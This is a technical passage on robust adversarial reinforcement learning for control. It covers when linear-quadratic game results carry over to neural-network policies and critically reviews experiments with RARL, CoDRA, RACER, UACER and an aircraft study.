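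A rough model can still provide a starting controller for training. Suppose the designer estimates A as 2.6 instead of 2.7 and solves the Riccati equation for the wrong system. The resulting gain of −5.23 robustly stabilizes the true system, with a worst-case cost of 35.2x₀² compared with the optimum of 33.97x₀². Training on the true system could then remove the 3.6 percent excess cost. Improving the model with more data would also remove it, so the choice depends on which takes fewer resources.

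The same objection applies to the norm oracle. A designer who can measure the norm and lower it to 1 can keep lowering it to get a robust controller without an adversary. Once the norm reaches 1, adversarial training is worthwhile only if the designer prefers the saddle point's balance between average cost and robustness.

Policy search is easier to justify when the controller must have a prescribed structure, because the Riccati equation generally gives a gain that lacks that structure, even if the model is perfect. However, the convergence theorems for the game assume an unrestricted gain that acts on the full state, so they don't cover these controllers.

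## Which assumptions carry over to neural-network policies

Most users of robust adversarial training have a simulated robot and a neural network, for which there is no Riccati equation to solve. The argument for applying the linear results to them is that the robot and its policy behave almost linearly near a rest state, so training there is close to an LQ game. Alternating training can destabilize an LQ game, so it can also destabilize the robot. The double loop should keep the robot stable and find the saddle point, because it does both in an LQ game.

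This argument draws on six premises:

1. The system is almost linear where training takes place.
2. The adversary pays a quadratic price for its disturbance and has no force limit.
3. The cost runs over an infinite horizon without discounting.
4. The controller is robustly stabilizing from the start.
5. The adversary comes close to its best response before every single natural-gradient step of the controller.
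6. The game has a saddle point in deterministic linear policies.

We can hope that the double loop will work on a robot only if all six premises hold, but the warning about alternation applies if just the first three do. This is because the failures occur when premise 4 or 5 is missing.

### Linear behaviour near a rest state

If the linear approximation at a rest state has an eigenvalue outside the unit circle, the nonlinear system is unstable there too, but the nonlinear terms determine where the state goes after it leaves. For example, adding −x³ to the scalar system with K = −4.6 and the adversary at L = 3 gives the closed loop x' = 1.08x − x³. The state leaves zero, as in the linear game, but settles at about ±0.28 instead of growing forever.

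Stability carries over only locally. With a +x³ term in the dynamics, the saddle-point controller gives x' = 0.227x + x³ when there is no disturbance, and the state returns to zero only if it starts below 0.88 in size. *Stabilizing Dynamical Systems via Policy Gradient Methods* (Perdomo, Umenberger and Simchowitz, 2021) proves a general bound on the safe radius, which is inversely proportional to the controller's linear cost raised to the power 3/2. The bound is very conservative. For the regulator with the +x³ term, it guarantees a radius of about 0.002, while the true radius is 0.80.

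Robustness in the linear sense doesn't necessarily enlarge this region. On a simulated cart-pole, Perdomo and colleagues measured a safe radius of 0.703 for the regulator designed from the linear approximation and 0.506 for the H-infinity controller. Policy gradient on the nonlinear simulator, still with a linear gain, gave a radius of up to 0.777. When they trained from starting states at a radius of about 0.75, some runs diverged and the gradient was no longer defined.

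Convergence proofs need more than local linearity. Hu and colleagues list the properties used to prove convergence for the linear-quadratic regulator: a coercive cost, gradient domination, smoothness and a connected feasible set. Smooth dynamics don't guarantee any of these properties when the policy parameters are a network's thousands of weights. Some robots also lack smooth dynamics. For example, a hopping robot's equations change abruptly when its foot touches the ground, and in RARL the adversary pushes on that foot.

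### A price on disturbance or a limit on force

Because Pinto and colleagues limit the adversary's force instead of charging for it, both linear failures take a different form.

Suppose the scalar adversary can choose any w between −1 and 1 without penalty. Its worst attack against K = −4.6 is a constant push in one direction. The state then levels off at 0.15/0.37 ≈ 0.41, with a cost of 3.6 per step, instead of the cost growing without bound. Every stabilizing controller now keeps the state bounded, so whether it is also robustly stabilizing no longer determines whether the adversary's problem has a solution. The total cost over an infinite horizon is infinite for every linear controller, so controllers have to be compared by average or discounted cost. If there is no other noise, K = −6 has the lowest worst-case average cost of any linear gain, whatever the force limit. The same gain is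 the limiting controller as γ → 0.912 in the game that penalizes the adversary's force.

The failure from K = −6.6 partly remains. The adversary's best policy there is again to push the state further past zero, now with full force, which gives the controller a cost of 1.88 per step. If the controller then trains against that policy while it is frozen, its average cost falls to 0.47 at the old saddle-point gain, 0.11 at K = −4 and 0.09 at K ≈ −3.78, the edge of the stabilizing range. The slope isn't zero at the edge, so the next gradient step can cross it. At K = −3.5 the state grows by 12.5 percent per step on its own, and the adversary's push holds it back only while it is smaller than 1.2. Beyond that the state diverges, which in a robot simulator means a fall and a lost episode. The cap removes the reward for letting the state grow, but the controller still learns to rely on the frozen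 adversary's push.

An adversary with no penalty on its force has an incentive to use all of it. If its network limits the output with a tanh function, as in Lee and Lee's experiments, the function's slope is almost zero near the limit, so the adversary may be slow to change direction after the controller changes.

Some deep methods restore the penalty on the disturbance. Lee and Lee (2025), in *Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation*, subtract γ²|w|² from the cost and adapt γ during training, raising it whenever the estimated value of the game is positive. In the LQ game, the value from any nonzero start is positive at every γ, so this rule would keep raising γ until the adversary hardly acted. Exploration noise may prevent this in practice, since the penalty also applies to the noise.

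Lee and Lee's 2026 method lets the adversary maximize the ratio of cost to disturbance energy. Rearranging its gradient shows that this amounts to a price of

(cost + 1) / (disturbance energy + 1)

per unit of squared disturbance, where both quantities are current estimates. Disturbances therefore become more expensive when the controller is doing badly. As the paper points out, the ratio for one controller and one adversary is not a bound over all disturbances, so it does not replace the H-infinity guarantee.

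### Discounting and short episodes

Deep reinforcement learning usually multiplies the cost at step t by λᵗ, where λ is a discount factor slightly below 1. (The usual symbol is γ, which here stands for the attenuation level.) For a linear system, the discounted cost equals the undiscounted cost of a system whose matrices are all multiplied by √λ. The discounted cost is therefore finite whenever √λ times the original system's spectral radius is below 1.

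With λ = 0.99, this allows spectral radii up to 1.005. Take a scalar loop with multiplier 1.004. Its discounted cost is

1 / (1 − 0.99 × 1.004²) ≈ 484

times the cost of the first step, although the state reaches 54 times its starting value after a thousand steps and never stops growing.

Such a controller still has a much higher discounted cost than a good one. In the scalar system, it has K ≈ −3.77 and a cost of about 7,400x₀², compared with about 32x₀² for the regulator, so a learner that minimizes the discounted cost moves away from it. The problem is more serious when the optimal discounted controller is itself unstable. In the scalar regulator problem, this happens for λ below about 0.355. *Discounted LQR* (De Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two state variables in which the optimal controller is unstable for λ between 0.02 and 0.12 but stable on both sides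 of that range. Perdomo and colleagues prove that tuning the cost can't rule this out. They fix one matrix A and show that, for any positive definite cost and any λ small enough that applying no control has finite discounted cost, there is a controllable system with that A whose optimal discounted controller is unstable.

The definition of discounted cost gives a simple stability check. Let V(x) be the discounted cost from state x onward, c the cost of the current step, and x' the next state, so V(x) = c + λV(x'). Then V falls from one step to the next exactly when c exceeds (1 − λ)V(x). If this holds at every state of a linear system with positive costs, the system is stable. With λ = 0.99, each step must account for more than 1 percent of the remaining cost. In the loop with multiplier 1.004, it accounts for only 0.2 percent. De Brusse and colleagues show that conditions of this kind can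 reject stable controllers. In their example, the system is stable for every λ above 0.12, but one such condition certifies stability only for λ ≥ 0.97, and their new condition certifies it for λ ≥ 0.30.

The effect of discounting depends on how fast the instability grows. A discount factor of 0.99 barely affects the scalar game, moving the upper edge of the robustly stabilizing interval from −4.95 to −4.93. But for a robot that acts every 0.02 seconds, the same discount factor gives an effective horizon of only about two seconds, while an instability that multiplies the state by 1.004 at each step takes three and a half seconds to double it.

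A fixed episode length hides slow instability in the same way. Over 100 steps, a multiplier of 1.004 enlarges the state by only about half. However, the cost in the priced game can be unlimited even in short episodes, and at K = −4.6 seven steps were enough.

Ending the episode when the robot falls bounds the cost of any controller, so the cost no longer forms a barrier around the stabilizing set. If costs are positive and a fall has no penalty, falling early lowers the total cost. In Lee and Lee's two-link pendulum task, a fall costs 10. With a discount factor of λ = 0.99, a cost of 0.1 per step forever also adds up to 10, so a controller that can stay upright only at more than 0.1 per step gets a lower total cost by falling.

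### Starting from a random network

Near a rest state, a smooth policy network acts like a linear controller whose gain is minus the slope of its output. If the initial outputs are small, this gain is close to zero. In the scalar system, a gain of K = 0 is far from the robustly stabilizing interval, between −6.66 and −4.95, and multiplies the state by 2.7 at each step. A gain of zero does not stabilize an upright pendulum either.

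When a task is stable without control, K = 0 can be a safe starting controller. If A were 0.5 instead of 2.7, for example, K = 0 would have an H-infinity norm of 0.3 and so would be robustly stabilizing at γ = 1.44. A swimming robot in a viscous fluid may be closer to this case. The lack of a safe starting controller is therefore mainly a problem for balancing tasks.

Discounting can help here. *Policy iteration for discrete-time systems with discounted costs* (2024) notes that one reason to discount is that a starting policy can have finite discounted cost without being stabilizing. Perdomo and colleagues use this in a method called discount annealing. They choose λ small enough that doing nothing has finite cost, run policy gradient, raise λ until the cost has grown by a factor between 2.5 and 8, and repeat until λ = 1. Solving each stage exactly in the scalar system gives the following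 sequence.

| Discount factor λ | Best gain K | Multiplier of the true system |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | −0.78 | 2.35 |
| 0.17 | −1.61 | 1.97 |
| 0.24 | −2.77 | 1.46 |
| 0.44 | −4.20 | 0.81 |
| 1 | −5.20 | 0.36 |

The first three controllers don't stabilize the system, but each has a finite cost at the next discount factor. The method ends at the regulator, which then has to pass the test for robust stability.

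Perdomo and colleagues proved that discount annealing stabilizes linear systems, and smooth nonlinear systems near their rest state. On the cart-pole, it needed at most nine rounds in each of 20 trials. The nonlinear version needs a simulator that can shrink the state by a factor of √λ at every step, because discounting and damping are not equivalent for nonlinear systems. Both proofs concern linear gains, so whether the same schedule gives a neural network a safe initial policy is an open question.

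### The adversary's best response and the natural gradient

RARL's policy optimizer, trust region policy optimization, limits how much the policy's behaviour can change in one update, so it is closely related to the natural gradient. Methods that update the weights with an ordinary gradient optimizer are less like the updates the theorem covers. Neither type of method has the theorem's safe stepsize, which depends on the worst-case cost matrix.

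In the scalar example, the controller's update still works when the adversary is poorly trained. At K = −6.6, a single adversary update of the largest allowed size already gives the controller 90 percent of the exact natural gradient. Poor adversary training weakens the evidence of safety more, because the cost against a half-trained adversary understates the worst case.

Neural-network adversaries may also stop improving early. *Keep on Going* (2025), on training humanoid robots, notes that a zero-sum attacker isn't guaranteed to keep improving, and that when it stops, the controller overfits to a weak opponent. It therefore rewards the attacker separately for causing unsafe failures. The game is then no longer zero-sum, so the convergence theorems for the zero-sum LQ game don't apply. In general-sum LQ games, gradient play can cycle around an equilibrium.

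### Whether a saddle point exists

A game without a penalty on disturbance may have no saddle point in deterministic policies. Suppose both players act once, at the same time, on a system at rest. The next state is u + w, where the controller chooses u to minimize its square and the adversary chooses w between −1 and 1 to maximize it. If the adversary always plays w = 1, the controller's best response is u = −1. The adversary then prefers w = −1, the controller responds with u = 1, and the cycle repeats. A saddle point exists if the adversary can randomize. When it plays 1 or −1 with equal probability, the controller's best choice is u = 0. A saddle point also exists if the adversary incurs a penalty of cw² with c > 1, because both players then choose zero.

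Equilibria in random policies are easier to guarantee. Wu and colleagues state that the RARL game has a Nash equilibrium if there are finitely many states and actions, but this doesn't cover continuous forces and joint angles. For continuous-time control, *Ternary Policy Iteration Algorithm for Nonlinear Robust Control* (2020) gives a necessary condition due to Isaacs. At every state, it must not matter which player commits to its current input first. This holds if the two inputs enter the dynamics and the cost in separate terms.

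*Optimal H∞ control based on stable manifold of discounted Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation* (2024) proves that a nonlinear game whose objective penalizes the disturbance has a stabilizing saddle-point solution in a region around the rest state, provided the discount rate is small enough.

With neural-network policies, training may stop away from a saddle point even if one exists. In the LQ game, under the usual assumptions, every stationary pair that keeps the system stable is the saddle point. Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics*, give a simple game that lacks this property. One player maximizes θ²ω² − θω over θ while the other minimizes it over ω. The only equilibrium is (0, 0), but both gradients also vanish on the curve θω = 0.5, where the maximizing player is at its worst choice of θ. They prove that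 small gradient steps starting from θω > 0.5 end on that curve.

Their summary includes the claim that other starting points lead to the equilibrium, which can't be right for infinitesimal steps. The two players' movements change θ² and ω² by equal and opposite amounts, so the distance from (0, 0) stays constant unless a player reaches the limit of its range. Kamalaruban and colleagues propose adding noise to the updates and searching for a distribution over policies instead. They present this as a more stable way to train and leave open whether such a random equilibrium is a better goal.

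### What a failure proves and what a success proves

One linear counterexample is enough to refute the claim that alternating training is safe whenever it starts from a stabilizing policy. Anyone who claims that alternation is safe for robots therefore has to identify what makes it safe, such as the force limit or the short episodes.

The scalar runs don't show how often alternation fails on robots. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that RARL's dynamics are often unstable in practice and cites a 2020 paper by Zhang and others, apparently the linear-quadratic study. That study trains no neural networks, so it can't show how often RARL is unstable in practice.

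A convergence theorem for LQ games doesn't carry over as widely, because it may rest on a property that other games lack. For example, simultaneous updates approach the saddle point of the LQ game because each player's cost curves upward there in that player's own parameters. The simpler game where one player maximizes πθ over π and the other minimizes it over θ has no such curvature. A simultaneous step of size η multiplies the distance from the saddle point by √(1 + η²), so the players spiral outwards. The 2026 paper uses this game to show that plain gradient descent-ascent can fail to converge. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that their double loop works beyond LQ games, and they list nonlinear systems as future work.

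### Practical advice

The linear theory still suggests ways to train a network. The table gives the strength of the evidence for each.

| Advice | Evidence in linear systems | Status for networks |
|---|---|---|
| Make the controller robust before switching on the adversary | Proved sufficient for the double loop, simulated for single-step and simultaneous updates | Conjectured |
| Take one controller step per full adversary update | Proved for small natural-gradient steps from a robust start | Conjectured |
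| Begin with expensive disturbances and lower the price in stages | Proved that each solved stage gives a safe start for a slightly lower price | Conjectured |
| Monitor the disturbance gain as well as the return | Proved that a gain below γ means robust stability, and that a finite return doesn't | A measured gain is only a lower bound on the worst case |
| Test without the adversary for much longer than a training episode | Proved that a finite discounted cost can hide instability | Detects only failures from the starting states tested |
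| Raise the discount factor in stages to find a first controller | Proved | Conjectured; proved for linear gains and simulated on a nonlinear cart-pole |

One can measure the gain as in the linear case, by applying disturbances of different frequencies. In a nonlinear system, the gain also depends on the size of the disturbance, so the test needs several sizes. An adversary trained from scratch against the frozen controller may find worse disturbances than any on a fixed list.

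Of the recommendations, training the adversary fully before each controller step takes the most compute. If the adversary needs 100 updates, each controller step takes 101 updates in total, compared with two when the players alternate single updates. A designer without enough compute could alternate single updates from a robust start, but without a guarantee.

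## Experiments with neural-network policies and learned disturbances

Experiments with neural networks show that robust adversarial training often goes wrong, but they don't establish whether the causes are the same as in the LQ game. In the LQ game, training can destabilize the system even with exact gradients, either because the starting controller is fragile or because one player trains too long against a frozen opponent. Deep reinforcement learning adds other possible causes. The adversary may be stronger than any controller could withstand. The critic, the network that estimates future reward, may be inaccurate. The controller may also explore too little to find good behaviour, even without an adversary.

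### Early results

Pinto and colleagues reported in 2017 that RARL made training more stable, meaning that results varied less between training runs. The linear analysis uses "stability" in a different sense, so the two findings need not conflict. For each task, they trained 50 policies with RARL and 50 with the same optimizer but no adversary, starting from different random weights. On four simulated robots, the RARL policies earned a higher average reward with a smaller spread, even in tests without disturbances. They also trained new adversaries against the finished policies, and the RARL policies again did better.

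These tests don't show whether the robots stayed stable during training. The task closest to the scalar example is balancing a pendulum on a cart, where both methods earned similar rewards. Pinto and colleagues warn that a controller may overfit to a fixed adversary and give this as a reason to let the adversary learn. However, RARL keeps the adversary fixed during each of the controller's turns, which is when the linear run from K = −6.6 fails.

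Zhai, Luo and colleagues, in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, a paper at the 2022 AAAI conference, argue that a strong adversary is easier to learn than a stabilizing controller. On a double pendulum, for example, a push on the arm easily topples the system, while balancing it takes long practice. They therefore train both players with a penalty based on the inequality

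F(s') − F(s) ≤ ½(λ²‖w‖ − ‖r‖)

which should hold on average. F is a learned function of the state s, w is the disturbance and r is the reward signal. The inequality resembles the one-step condition for a robustly stabilizing controller, with F in place of xᵀPx and λ in place of γ.

The linear guarantee doesn't easily carry over to neural-network policies. In H-infinity control, r is a cost to be kept small, but here it is the reward, which the controller tries to increase. The theorem behind the method also requires F to be nonnegative, but Zhai and colleagues fit F to an estimate of the advantage, which is negative for any action that is worse than average.

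Each method was trained with seven random seeds, and the masses of two body parts were then varied. The table gives the number of mass combinations, out of 100, in which a policy failed less than 2 percent of the time. A policy failed if it did not last a set number of steps, so this test comes closer to measuring stability than a comparison of average rewards does.

| Task | No adversary | RARL | Random masses in training | Dissipation constraint |
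|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 59.2 | 72.8 | 78.0 | 77.1 |
| Double pendulum | 36.3 | 40.6 | 33.3 | 44.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 66.7 | 82.5 | 84.3 | 87.3 |
| Hopper | 14.6 | 20.4 | 22.0 | 38.4 |

RARL beat ordinary training on all four tasks, including both pendulums. Alternating training can therefore produce useful controllers for unstable systems, at least with the force limits in this experiment.

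### An adversary that is too strong

In a second experiment, Zhai and colleagues varied the limit on the adversary's force from 1.3 to 5.8. On both pendulums, RARL's success rate fell quickly once the limit passed a certain level, while the constrained method tolerated higher limits. The limit made little difference on HalfCheetah, which is harder to destabilize. On Hopper, both methods' results fluctuated.

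The linear theory also suggests that balancing tasks would cause the most trouble, but it doesn't explain why the force limit matters. In a linear system, doubling the limit doubles every state and every control force, so the same gain remains best. The limit can change the outcome only through something nonlinear, such as the cart motor's maximum force.

Suppose the controller in the scalar example can apply at most one unit of force, and the adversary at most W. The controller can then keep the state from growing only if the state is within (0.45 − 0.15W)/1.7 of zero. But the adversary can always push the state at least 0.15W from zero, because it can choose the direction of its push after learning the controller's policy. If W exceeds about 1.11, this push takes the state outside that range, and every controller fails, no matter how training is initialized or scheduled.

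This may be why RARL collapsed on the pendulums. The constrained method's success at the same limits doesn't rule this out, because its constraint also restrains the adversary, which may not have used all the force available.

Strong disturbances can also prevent learning without an adversary. In a 2025 quadrotor study, Lee and Lee found that four standard algorithms failed to learn reasonable policies under severe random disturbances. Only one player was learning, so alternating training can't explain those failures.

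### Making disturbances expensive

The method in the quadrotor study is the closest to the LQ game because it penalizes the adversary's disturbance quadratically. Both players update at every step.

Lee and Lee compared this method with the standard algorithms DDPG, TD3, SAC and PPO, which they trained in random winds of up to 5 m/s. They tested each method over 500 episodes but don't state how many times they trained it. On the first of three flight paths, with winds of up to 5 m/s, the average cost (lower is better) was −9.2 for the new method and −7.6 for DDPG, the next best. With winds of up to 20 m/s, the costs were −5.0 and 0.2. The comparison doesn't include RARL, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the penalty and how much from having a learned adversary.

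The study also reports what it calls an average H-infinity norm, computed by dividing the cost of each step by the squared disturbance. This ratio is a poor guide to robustness. For a linear system, the true norm doesn't depend on the size of the disturbance, but the ratio fell from 247 to 59 on the first path when the wind limit rose from 5 to 15 m/s, probably because steps with almost no wind produce huge ratios. At 20 m/s, it was 140 for the new method and 77 for DDPG, even though the new method had a much lower cost.

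CoDRA, a 2026 method by Lee and Lee, rewards the adversary for cost per unit of disturbance energy. It has no formal H-infinity guarantee, so the evidence for it is experimental. They compared CoDRA with six baselines and trained each method with 20 seeds. For the tests, they replaced the adversary with a constant sideways force. The table shows the average discounted costs on the double pendulum.

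| Force | CoDRA's cost | Best baseline's cost | Best baseline | CoDRA's fall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.91 | Random force in training | 0% |
| 2 | 0.62 | 2.54 | Random force in training | 0% |
| 4 | 2.63 | 5.13 | RARL | 8% |
| 6 | 7.29 | 8.01 | RARL | 78% |

CoDRA had the lowest cost at every force level, though its lead at a force of 6 was only marginally significant. It also had the lowest cost in eight of the nine combinations of link masses. The exception was a light lower link with a heavy upper one, where CoDRA's cost was 6.17 and the best baseline's was 1.65. Averaged over all nine combinations, CoDRA's lead over training with random forces was not statistically clear.

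On the single pendulum, CoDRA had no advantage over the best baselines. Its average cost was 1.91 without a disturbance, compared with 0.59 for RARL, and 34.1 under the largest force, compared with 28.5 for RARL. Neither difference was significant, because CoDRA's results varied widely between seeds. Lee and Lee suggest that CoDRA helps most where an unrestrained adversary would be most destabilizing.

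The training schedule may also explain the double-pendulum results. The RARL baseline alternated between players in blocks of ten episodes, or up to 2,000 steps per turn, while CoDRA updated both players at every step. CoDRA therefore removed the long turns and also restrained the adversary, and the linear analysis suggests that both changes should help. If all methods had the same budget of 100,000 steps, as the listed settings imply, RARL's controller also got only about half as many updates as CoDRA's. Testing RARL with updates to both players at every step would have separated these effects.

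However, long turns aren't always harmful. On the single pendulum, RARL also alternated in blocks of ten episodes but had the lowest average cost both without a disturbance and under the largest force.

The fall rates measure stability more directly than the costs do, but they can detect only fast instability, because a double-pendulum episode starts within 0.01 of the upright position in each coordinate and lasts at most 200 steps.

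### Penalizing risky states

One can also restrain the adversary by penalizing the states it causes. RACER, the 2026 method by Wu and colleagues, gives the adversary the reward

−(r + R(s))

where r is the controller's reward and R(s) grows as the robot gets closer to failure, for example when its torso is too low. The adversary therefore loses reward when the robot is already in danger.

Wu and colleagues tested the effect of changing the strength of attacks in risky states on a simulated walker, with five seeds per version. Weakening the attacks led to higher returns and less variation than leaving them unchanged, while strengthening them made training severely unstable. These results support the view that where and how hard the adversary pushes affects training.

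A penalty on the state can prevent the failure in the scalar game too. At K = −4.6, the adversary has no best response because the disturbance penalty is too small. Adding a penalty of 10x² at every step to the adversary's objective, without changing the controller's, would give the adversary a best response. This change would make the game non-zero-sum, as RACER's is.

### Errors in the critic

RACER builds on SAC, which trains two critics and uses the lower of their two estimates to avoid overestimating rewards. The more the critics disagree, the further the lower estimate falls below their average. Wu and colleagues argue that adversarial disturbances increase this disagreement, so the controller learns from estimates that are too low. RACER therefore also penalizes disagreement between the critics.

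*UACER* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had earlier changed only the critic. It replaced the two critics with five and used the average of their estimates plus a bonus for disagreement, whose weight falls from 1 to about 0.19 during training. UACER and RACER both build on QARL, a variant of RARL that makes the adversary more rational as training proceeds. For each finished controller, the researchers trained a new adversary and measured the controller's return against it. The table shows the average returns and their standard deviations over five seeds on the two tasks that appear in both papers.

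| Method | Walker-Run | Cheetah-Run |
|---|---|---|
| RARL | 258 ± 50 | 268 ± 52 |
| QARL | 254 ± 47 | 293 ± 42 |
| UACER | 342 ± 8 | 313 ± 30 |
| RACER | 300 ± 47 | 310 ± 27 |

The two papers give identical baseline figures for these tasks, but the RACER paper doesn't compare its method with UACER. The UACER paper labels the spreads as standard errors, but some are larger than the average return, which is impossible for the standard error of five nonnegative returns. The RACER paper correctly labels the same figures as standard deviations.

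UACER clearly outperforms RARL on Walker-Run. RACER's 42-point lead there is only about 1.4 times the standard error of the difference. On Cheetah-Run, neither method is clearly better than QARL.

Wu and colleagues also tested UACER with one part removed at a time. Performance fell most when they went back to using the lowest critic estimate. This is good evidence that value estimation affects the outcome, because the rest of the algorithm stayed the same. But the bonus for disagreement also encourages exploration, so the benefit may come from trying more actions as well as from better estimates.

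Exploration probably matters most on the paper's sparse cart-pole task, where the controller must swing the pole up and earns no reward until it nearly succeeds. Against a new adversary, RARL scored 107 ± 183 and UACER 335 ± 7. RARL's low average and wide spread suggest that most of its runs scored close to zero. Those runs may never have learned to swing the pole up, which is a different failure from losing a stabilizing controller during training.

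Neither paper tests the improved critic in ordinary training without an adversary. If the critic helped just as much there, its benefit would have little to do with the game. Both papers also omit training a new adversary against the ordinary SAC controller, on the grounds that SAC has no adversary. But one can train an adversary against any finished controller, as Pinto and colleagues did for their baseline. Without this comparison, the attack tests can't show that adversarial training produces a more robust controller than ordinary training.

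The evidence for RACER's critic penalty is weaker. On Walker-Run, the robustness score was 214 without the penalty, 264 with a weight of 10⁻⁴, 205 with 10⁻³ and 216 with 10⁻². With standard deviations of around 50 and only five seeds, much of this variation could be due to chance.

The UACER paper also makes two flawed theoretical claims. It says the method inherits guaranteed convergence to a Nash equilibrium from RARL and two later methods, but the linear examples show that RARL's schedule can fail to converge. A theorem also bounds the average error of the combined critic estimate by 0.15σ with the paper's settings, where σ is the standard deviation of one critic's error. The proof ignores the error that remains after combining the critics. Even if the critics are independent and unbiased with normally distributed errors, the average of five is typically off by about 0.36σ.

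### Instability or slow learning

Wu and colleagues also measured stability during training. Every five rounds, they evaluated the controller without an adversary under different masses and friction levels, then averaged the percentage drops in return between consecutive evaluations.

| Method | Sparse cart-pole | Walker-Run | Hopper-Hop | Cheetah-Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no adversary | 60.5 | 3.4 | 33.4 | 4.5 |
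| RARL | 56.4 | 3.9 | 30.2 | 6.9 |
| QARL | 35.7 | 4.5 | 35.6 | 8.7 |
| UACER | 17.4 | 1.7 | 27.9 | 7.7 |

Ordinary SAC had drops of about the same size as RARL on three of the four tasks, so the adversary doesn't seem to be the main cause of these fluctuations. Cheetah-Run was the only task where all the adversarial methods in the table had larger average drops than SAC, and the differences were small compared with the spread between runs. A drop in return doesn't necessarily mean that the system became unstable, since a robot can get a lower return by walking more slowly.

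Training time is another clue, because more training should help a controller that is just learning slowly but shouldn't help much if alternating training drives the controller into instability. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty*, Marquis, Wilhelm and colleagues (2025) trained controllers to follow a path with a simulated small aircraft. They trained some against an adversary that changed the aircraft's aerodynamic coefficients within fixed limits and, for comparison, others with random changes under the same limits.

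Each setting had four trained policies, and each policy was tested in 1,000 trials. After 100 rounds of training, the adversarially trained policies had an average path error of 5.83 metres, compared with 4.76 metres for those trained with random changes. After 500 rounds, the adversarially trained policies averaged 4.21 metres and the others 4.94 metres, and all four adversarially trained policies did better than all four of the others. The poor early result was therefore temporary, which fits slow learning better than it fits the kind of failure seen in the linear case.

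An untrained network may also have been safer on the aircraft than on a pendulum. The network's output is a correction to control settings calculated for steady flight, so an untrained network with small outputs keeps the controls close to those settings. With the paper's aerodynamic coefficients, the aircraft also tends to turn back into the airflow after a small disturbance in pitch or yaw.

In an example flight, the adversary mostly stayed at its limits, which Marquis and colleagues attribute to the lack of any penalty for large changes. They tested all the learned controllers against an adversary trained on a separate, model-based controller. This makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't show how each controller would perform against its own worst case. They measured path error and control effort, but not stability.

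### Testing the linear explanation

The table compares the seven studies.

| Study | Main change | Main comparison | Policies per setting | Measure of stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinto and colleagues | Learned adversary | Same optimizer without an adversary | 50 | Variation between runs |
| Zhai and colleagues | Constraint on both players | RARL, ordinary training, random masses | 7 | Survival in tests |
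| Lee and Lee, quadrotor | Price of disturbance | Four algorithms with random wind | Not stated | None |
| Lee and Lee, CoDRA | Adversary's objective and update schedule | RARL and five others | 20 | Falls in tests |
| Wu and colleagues, UACER | Critic | SAC, RARL and three variants | 5 | Drops in return during training |
| Wu and colleagues, RACER | Adversary's reward and critic | SAC, RARL and three variants | 5 | Variation in return |
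| Marquis and colleagues | Learned adversary | Random model errors | 4 | None |

None of these studies isolates the effect of the starting controller or of the ratio of controller updates (N_K) to adversary updates (N_L) per round. Zhai and colleagues mention earlier work by Gu, Jia and Choset that updated the adversary less often, and say that such adjustments help somewhat but make it hard to balance robustness against stable training.

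Varying the length of the controller's turns would be especially informative because the explanations predict different results. Wu and colleagues argue that the controller struggles because the adversary changes before the controller has converged. If so, longer turns should help. They would also give the critic more time to adjust to the current adversary. In the linear run from K = −6.6, however, the controller destabilizes the system because its turn is too long.

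| Change, with all else equal | If the linear failures are the cause | If critic error is the cause | If the adversary is too strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer controller turns | Worse | Better | Little effect |
| Robust starting controller | Better, if controller turns are short | Little effect | Little effect |
| More accurate value estimates | Little effect | Better | Little effect |
| Lower force limit | Little effect near the rest state | Possibly better | Better |

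The double pendulum would suit this test because RARL has trouble with it at high force limits. Every version should use the same total number of controller updates, so that longer turns don't also mean more training. Researchers could check the starting controller by linearizing the simulator and the policy around the upright position, then computing the spectral radius and H-infinity norm.

Repeating this calculation during each controller turn would reveal the kind of failure seen from K = −6.6. Evaluations between rounds can't show when such a failure begins.

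The test would also need more runs than most of these studies used. With 20 runs per version, researchers would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 50 to 10 percent, but with five they would usually miss it.
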